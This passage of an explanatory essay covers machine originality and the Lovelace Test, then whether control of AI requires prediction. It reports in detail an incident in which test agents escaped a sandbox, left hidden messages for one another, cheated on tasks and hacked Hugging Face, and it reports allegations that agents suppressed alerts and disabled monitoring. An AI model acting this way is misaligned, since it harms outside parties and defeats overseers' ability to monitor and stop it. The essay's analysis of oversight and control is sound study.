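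*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this idea to networks with many layers. The method calculates how each layer changes the average, spread and finer details of the distribution of values, and needs less computation than random trials to reach a given accuracy. But it has been shown to work only for wide, untrained networks with random weights. It also estimates an average, so it could miss a rare but disastrous output.

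The paper conjectures that similar reasoning could match any method of estimation, even for trained networks, if the person doing it also knew how the training had gone. If that is right, people could estimate how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play.

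## Whether surprise shows originality or only the observer's ignorance

Researchers were surprised when models trained on insecure code gave dangerous medical advice, but few people would call those models original for doing so. Turing's critics think he missed this difference between surprise and originality when he answered Lovelace's remark about originality with a point about surprise.

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) called Turing's answer "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, according to a passage reprinted by Mind Matters (2020). They accepted that careless programming or a failed circuit can make a computer do things nobody intended, but denied that the computer originates anything when this happens.

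### Trivial surprises

In *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (2017), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix objects that Turing considered only one kind of surprise, and she calls his surprises trivial "because calculation failures are expected". An engineer who guesses a voltage without checking it knows that some guesses will be wrong. The surprise comes entirely from how the engineer reads the result, not from any attempt by the machine to surprise.

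Other surprises make people revise how they understand themselves or the world. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), Delacroix gives AlphaGo's move 37 as an example, because it forced Go experts to reconsider shared assumptions about strategy. Most of the public could not see anything odd in the move and were surprised instead that a machine could surprise the experts.

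Delacroix does not think that even this shows originality, since a rainbow can also fill people with wonder. In her view, to originate something, someone has to interpret what other people expect and challenge it while remaining intelligible to them. AlphaGo had only what she calls operational autonomy, like a pupil who has mastered long division. Creative autonomy would require being able to question and change the rules or conventions. She concludes that Lovelace was right about today's learning machines, and that a better question than Turing's is whether people can surprise computers.

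Delacroix's standard is hard to apply consistently. Lee Sedol also followed the rules of Go when he played the move that won him the fourth game, and he was presumably trying to win, not to challenge expectations. If his move was original, following the rules cannot disqualify AlphaGo's move 37. Delacroix could answer that Lee understood what other players would expect. But AlphaGo had a network that estimated this, so she would have to show that such an estimate isn't understanding. Language models raise the same difficulty, because they can describe social expectations in detail and people disagree about whether they understand those expectations.

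Delacroix is right that Turing's surprises are poor evidence of originality, but they are still good evidence against the claim that makers know what their programs will do. The unchecked number that destroyed Ariane 5 was also a trivial surprise in her sense.

### The teacher's share

In 1950 Turing also answered critics who attributed his surprise at machines to a "creative mental act" of his own. He wrote that finding something surprising requires just as much of such an act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". If the observer's part in the surprise meant that a machine deserved no credit, a poet would deserve none either.

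The critic therefore needs another reason to treat the machine differently, and the obvious one is that it has no thoughts or feelings behind its output. Turing said that this led back to the argument from consciousness, which he had already discussed. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued that no machine would equal a brain until "thoughts and emotions felt" could lead it to write a sonnet. Turing replied that, on the most extreme version of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The same would be true of other people, and we normally avoid that problem by adopting the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

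This reply removes one reason to deny the machine credit without giving a reason to grant it. Turing's list includes a book, for example, and a detective story can astonish its readers even though the author, if anyone, originated the plot.

Turing had addressed credit more directly two years earlier in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report that Copeland reprints. He considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine is "nothing but a reflection of the intelligence of its creator", and compared it to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but "would not claim the results themselves" unless he had communicated them to the pupil. He would have foreseen in broad outline what the pupil might do, but none of the detail.

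Turing used the term "paper machine" for a person who strictly follows written rules using pencil, paper and eraser. He wrote that playing chess against one gave a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive. If a paper machine plays a clever move, neither the person who wrote the rules nor the person following them can easily claim to have thought of it, because the writer may never have considered that position and the follower may not know how to play chess.

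The paper machine did not necessarily think of the result; perhaps nobody did. The comparison with teaching is also imperfect, because a pupil arrives with abilities the teacher did not supply, whereas somebody wrote every rule the paper machine follows. A programmer therefore has a better claim to a program's results than a teacher has to a pupil's. But that claim rests on having written the method, and someone can deserve full credit for a method without knowing what it would produce.

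In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk of 1951, Turing took up Lovelace's word "originate". He agreed with her about computers as people then used them, because mathematicians planned the whole procedure in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about what would happen. But people could also give a machine orders without knowing where those orders would lead, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding germination. If a program did "something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something", rather than claim that the behaviour was implicit in the program and the originality entirely the programmer's.

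Turing did not count every unforeseen result as original. Earlier in the talk he said it was easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who does not know how it works, but that this would not solve the main problem of making a machine think. His Manchester program gave replies that nobody else could predict, but nobody found them interesting.

The trouble with Turing's criterion is that it depends on who is watching. Suppose two programmers run identical copies of a program, and only one has worked out the result beforehand. By Turing's criterion, the program has originated something for one programmer and nothing for the other, although both copies took the same steps. People do not judge each other this way. They still credit a composer with writing a melody even if a friend guessed how it would end.

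### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a test that a machine could not pass merely by surprising or fooling people. They named it after Lovelace, and it depends on what the designer of a system can explain. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, restates it in three conditions. A system passes if and only if:

1. It produces an output.
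2. The output results from processes the system can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced it.

*Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) gives a fuller version of the third condition, in which the explanation must appeal to the system's architecture, knowledge base and core functions. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks agrees that programs often produce unexpected results, but stresses that the test is whether the programmer can explain them in hindsight.

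An ordinary bug therefore fails the test. Java's binary search stopped with an error every time it searched the same very large list, so the error met the second condition, but it failed the third because Joshua Bloch could explain it from one line of code and the rules of Java's arithmetic. A one-time error caused by a faulty memory chip would have failed the second condition instead.

Riedl reports the objection that no system can pass the test, because anyone with the resources to build a system could also explain its output, given enough time. Suppose a deterministic program reaches an output after a billion steps. With the code and a record of the input, its designer can list every step and the instruction that caused it. The halting problem doesn't prevent this, because the run has already ended. Reading one step a second would take nearly 32 years, but a designer with unlimited time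 would finish. Riedl adds that learning systems fail too, because people can work out what data a system needed to produce its output.

A defender could answer that an explanation has to be something a person can follow, and a list of a billion steps is not. But then some systems would pass because of their mistakes. KataGo repeatedly loses to the ring attack, and its developer's explanation failed when tested. If nobody can explain the losses, they meet all three conditions, though nobody would call them creative. So the test is either impossible to pass or too easy, depending on what counts as an explanation.

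Bringsjord and colleagues' test also has the same weakness as Turing's criterion. If researchers explained KataGo's losses next year, KataGo would stop passing the test even though it hadn't changed. Bringsjord and colleagues criticised Turing for relying on people's failure to foresee what a machine does, but their own third condition relies on people's failure to explain it, so both criteria measure the limits of somebody's knowledge. According to Vice, Bringsjord has also claimed that engineers know exactly what to expect from their systems. The engineers who built Ariane 5 did not, but his test doesn't depend on that claim.

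*Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) argues that systems such as GPT-3, an early language model, come closer to passing the test because no expert devises each output. To repair the test, it would also require a system to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the idea as its own. The claim alone would prove little, because a programmer can make any program print "I thought of this".

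Riedl instead removed the condition about the designer's ignorance. In his version, a judge asks for something such as a story and sets any requirements that ordinary language can express. One example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The judge adds one requirement each time until the system fails, and the score is an average over many judges. It measures how well a system can meet new demands, whether or not its makers can explain the result. But this version no longer tests Lovelace's claim, because a system could meet every demand by following rules its makers wrote and understood.

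### An unforeseen proof

A program that proves theorems is a good case for comparing these views, because anyone can check whether its proof is correct. Suppose the program has to prove that a triangle ABC with equal sides AB and AC also has two equal angles. Its author expects it to draw a line from A to the middle of BC and compare the two halves, as in the proof she learned at school.

The program prints a shorter proof that needs no extra line. It compares triangle ABC with triangle ACB, the same triangle with its corners read in a different order. AB equals AC, AC equals AB, and the angle at A is the same in both. Two triangles that agree in two sides and the angle between them agree in everything else, so the angle at B equals the angle at C. The author had written a rule for comparing any two triangles but had never thought that the program might compare a triangle with itself.

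Samuel would say, correctly, that the proof came from the rules the program's author wrote. By Turing's 1948 standard, she can claim the method but not the proof, because she never gave the proof to the machine. By his 1951 standard, the machine originated something if the proof is interesting. Delacroix could agree that the proof taught the author something about what a comparison of triangles can be, and still deny that the program made any attempt to be original. The program also fails the Lovelace Test, because its author can find the step where it paired the triangle with itself and explain why her rule allowed this. A large trained model that printed the same proof might pass, because its makers might be unable to explain how it did so.

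The proof is also not new, since the Greek mathematician Pappus used it about 1,700 years ago. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom Riedl cites, holds that creative systems should be able to produce things that are valuable, novel and surprising. This proof is valuable and surprised the author, but it is novel only to people who don't know Pappus's version. A student who found it unaided would still impress most teachers, because they would assume that the student understood why it works. The author's surprise does not show whether a program must also understand this to originate a proof.

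Whether the author knew what the program would print is much easier to settle. Before running it, she could have written down the proof she expected, which would have included the line to the middle of BC. Everyone in the dispute could then agree that she had been wrong. Her mistake disproves step 4 of the five-step inference for this output, whether or not the machine originated anything. If she had predicted the proof correctly, people could still argue about its originality, because her prediction would not have changed how the program found it.

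## Whether control requires prediction

Step 5 of the inference is that makers who know what a machine will do are in control of it. Makers often do not know this, so it matters whether they can control a machine without that knowledge. In his 1960 article, Wiener argued that people could lose control even of a machine they were able to understand, because understanding takes time.

### Slow people and fast machines

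Wiener accepted that people can perhaps understand the behaviour of any machine they make "sooner or later". But he saw no guarantee that they would do so in much less time than the machine takes to run, or even within a given number of generations. By the time they understand it, the machine may have finished its task and done the damage. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before she can react. At 30 metres a second, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before she brakes, even if she understands the car perfectly and its brakes work.

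Correcting a machine takes information as well as the power to intervene. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which patients cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position, even though their muscles and motor nerves may be healthy. Similarly, an operator with a working switch cannot correct a machine if she has no way of knowing when to use it.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Bottle production is easy to predict, and six months is more than enough time to stop it. The owner loses control only because he learns about his unsold stock too late. The boy in the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, by contrast, can see the water rising as the enchanted broom fetches more, but he might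 drown while he searches his master's books for the spell to stop it.

Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to interfere, they "had better be quite sure" that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. This warning applies only to such machines, and people who can still correct a machine after starting it do not have to get everything right beforehand.

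### Dams, thermostats and switches

People often control things without predicting exactly how they will behave. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), the engineer Robert Fano compared computer technology to a river that nobody can stop, and advised people to "build dams" and waterworks "to control the flow". He meant the progress of computing in general, but the comparison also suits a single program. An engineer designing a dam needs to know how high the water can rise, but not the path of every eddy.

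A thermostat controls a room without predicting the weather or who will open a window. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when the room is too warm, so it corrects each error after the error appears. For this to work, the thermometer must be right, the heater must be strong enough, and the correction must come before the error does any harm. The last condition is a matter of arithmetic:

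largest error = fastest rate of change × (time to notice + time to respond)

The same formula applies to a program that makes payments for a company. Suppose the bank lets it send at most £10,000 an hour, an accountant checks the account every 24 hours, and stopping the program takes another two hours. The company can lose at most 10,000 × 26, or £260,000, whatever the program does. If the limit were £10,000 a second, someone would have to notice the fault and stop the program within 26 seconds to keep the loss that low. This is Wiener's problem, and the company can solve it without predicting any payments, either by slowing the program down or by making the response automatic.

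The bank's limit is a bound, meaning a statement that holds for everything the program might do. An operating system can set another bound, on access, by refusing a program's requests for any file that is not on a given list. The makers then need to know only that the program cannot open other files, not what it will do with the ones it can open. This is still a prediction, but a much less detailed one. The makers can even prove that some bounds hold.

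A person can switch off a program without knowing what has gone wrong, but somebody has to notice that something has, and the program must not be able to disable the switch. Stopping must also be safe. Turning off a heater does little harm, but turning off an aircraft's engines in flight may do more harm than the fault. Switching off a program also does not undo what it has already done, such as sending a message.

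To control a program without predicting what it will do, people therefore need either a limit that holds whatever the program does or a way to notice faults in time to correct them. Makers can fail to secure either. The limit is usually software too and may have its own bugs, although it is often far smaller than the program it limits, so people can check it more thoroughly. But a program that searches for ways around its limits may find a rare flaw that an ordinary program would almost never encounter by chance. The attackers that beat KataGo found its weakness through this kind of search.

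### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack into software. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use a computer and take many actions to complete a task. During the tests, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published two accounts of the break-in on 26 August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the results of its own investigation the same day.

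OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, to keep the agents off the internet, and it intended the agents to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the agents had access to an internal service that supplied software packages. They escaped through previously unknown flaws in that service and also used it to leave messages for each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

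The more detailed of the two company accounts, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, makes it possible to compare what the agents did with what people knew:

| Dates in 2026 | What agents did | What people learned |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another and reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw some of this late in the month |
| 26 June to 4 July | Took control of the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
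| 5 to 7 July | | After another alert, staff took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Got out again and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 13 to 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to connect its agents with Hugging Face on 20 July |

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and nearly eight weeks after agents first got past the restrictions on internet access. Nobody at OpenAI had stopped the attack. METR found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended then.

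An alarm gives people control only if somebody understands it well enough to act. OpenAI could intervene, since it stopped the tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July. In Wiener's terms, it suffered from ataxia and not paralysis. The responders on 27 June had already linked the activity to the test and to the improvised message board, but OpenAI writes that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or grasp the importance of the messages.

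The agents' speed made their activity harder to understand. METR's figures imply that they averaged nearly ten messages or files a minute, around the clock, for five days. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI systems they describe as often unreliable, and they warn that their data left out a small part of the activity.

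Predicting the attack in detail would have been very difficult, because somebody would also have had to predict the agents' mistake about how they were scored. Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. They found a way to get the required answers by cheating, but reasoned that an automated scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

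OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company has improved its monitoring since the attack with the benefit of hindsight. Still, it suggests that people could have stopped the agents without knowing what they would do next.

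### Closing the gap in time

On 27 June the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what staff must do when they are unsure. After the most severe alerts, they must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also wants systems that shut down severe cases automatically, and it writes that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". OpenAI thus accepts Wiener's argument and gives the part of the job that must be done quickly to another machine.

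That machine can fail too, so the OpenAI technical report recommends using several independent controls and not assuming that any of them is fully robust. If two controls each fail once in a hundred attempts, independently of each other, both fail only once in 10,000. Controls that share a weakness give much less protection, as happened with Ariane 5's two identical guidance units. The controls OpenAI used to separate the agents from the internet and from each other also shared a weakness, because both depended on the package service.

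Later events suggest the problem was not confined to July. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that an agent escaped its sandbox during training on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If the allegation is correct, the company had become much faster at noticing such problems but was still slow to respond, although its 30-minute rule covers only the most severe alerts.

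The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing and made 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and the figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If so, the monitoring was not independent of the agents.

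### Who answers for what nobody foresaw

The philosopher Andreas Matthias said in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is unfair to blame makers for what a machine does if they cannot predict it. People normally hold the operator or the manufacturer responsible for harm a machine causes. Matthias thought this was fair only if they had enough control over the machine, which requires knowing how it would behave and being able to act on that knowledge. He argued that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules it follows, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict its behaviour, even in principle. He concluded that nobody then has enough control to be responsible, so society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility.

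Control does not always require prediction, though the argument depends on the idea that it does. A company that could have capped a program's payments at £10,000 an hour, but chose not to, had the kind of control that matters, even if it could not predict a single payment. The gap exists only for harm that the makers could neither have foreseen nor limited.

Critics can also reply that knowingly running an unpredictable machine is a choice. A tiger's owner cannot predict whom it will bite, but she chose to keep it knowing that tigers bite. Wiener took a similar view in his 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report. Asked whether machines could declare war and doom mankind, he answered, "If we let them", and added that they would not do so unless people created "a setup by which they will".

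Courts have long accepted that someone can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing how it will happen. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an unforeseeable explosion that severely burned an eight-year-old boy. The House of Lords held the Post Office liable because anyone could foresee that a lamp might burn a child.

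The dispute over the Hugging Face attack depends partly on the same distinction. OpenAI's technical report attributes the agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. Both descriptions could be true. The chain of events was unusual, but OpenAI was testing how well the models could break into computers, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. When it resumed the tests on 7 July, it also knew that agents had taken over the package service.

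Bonta's case therefore depends heavily on what OpenAI knew. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied, in a statement quoted in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that the lawsuit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". If every major lab has identified the problem, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it, though OpenAI's complaint about being singled out may be fair.

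Both sides have compared AI to cars. Bonta said that the law is the same for "a car or a toy", and that nobody should build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, had earlier written that society made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, without stopping people from driving. Seat belts protect people without anyone having to predict a particular crash. But unlike a passenger who has agreed to ride in a car, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

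The reply to Matthias is weaker when the makers had no reason to expect harm of the relevant kind. Before 2025, for example, a developer who trained a model on insecure code to study security flaws had no reason to expect it to give users dangerous medical advice. The developer knew only that something might go wrong, and if that were enough for blame, every inventor would deserve it. A developer who does the same thing now has less of an excuse, because the effect is publicly known.

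The law can still make someone pay in such a case. Under strict liability, which many legal systems apply to the keepers of dangerous animals, the victim does not have to show that the keeper was careless. A legislature could extend this rule to AI systems, so that the developer has to compensate the person who followed the bad advice. Matthias would still be right that nobody was to blame.
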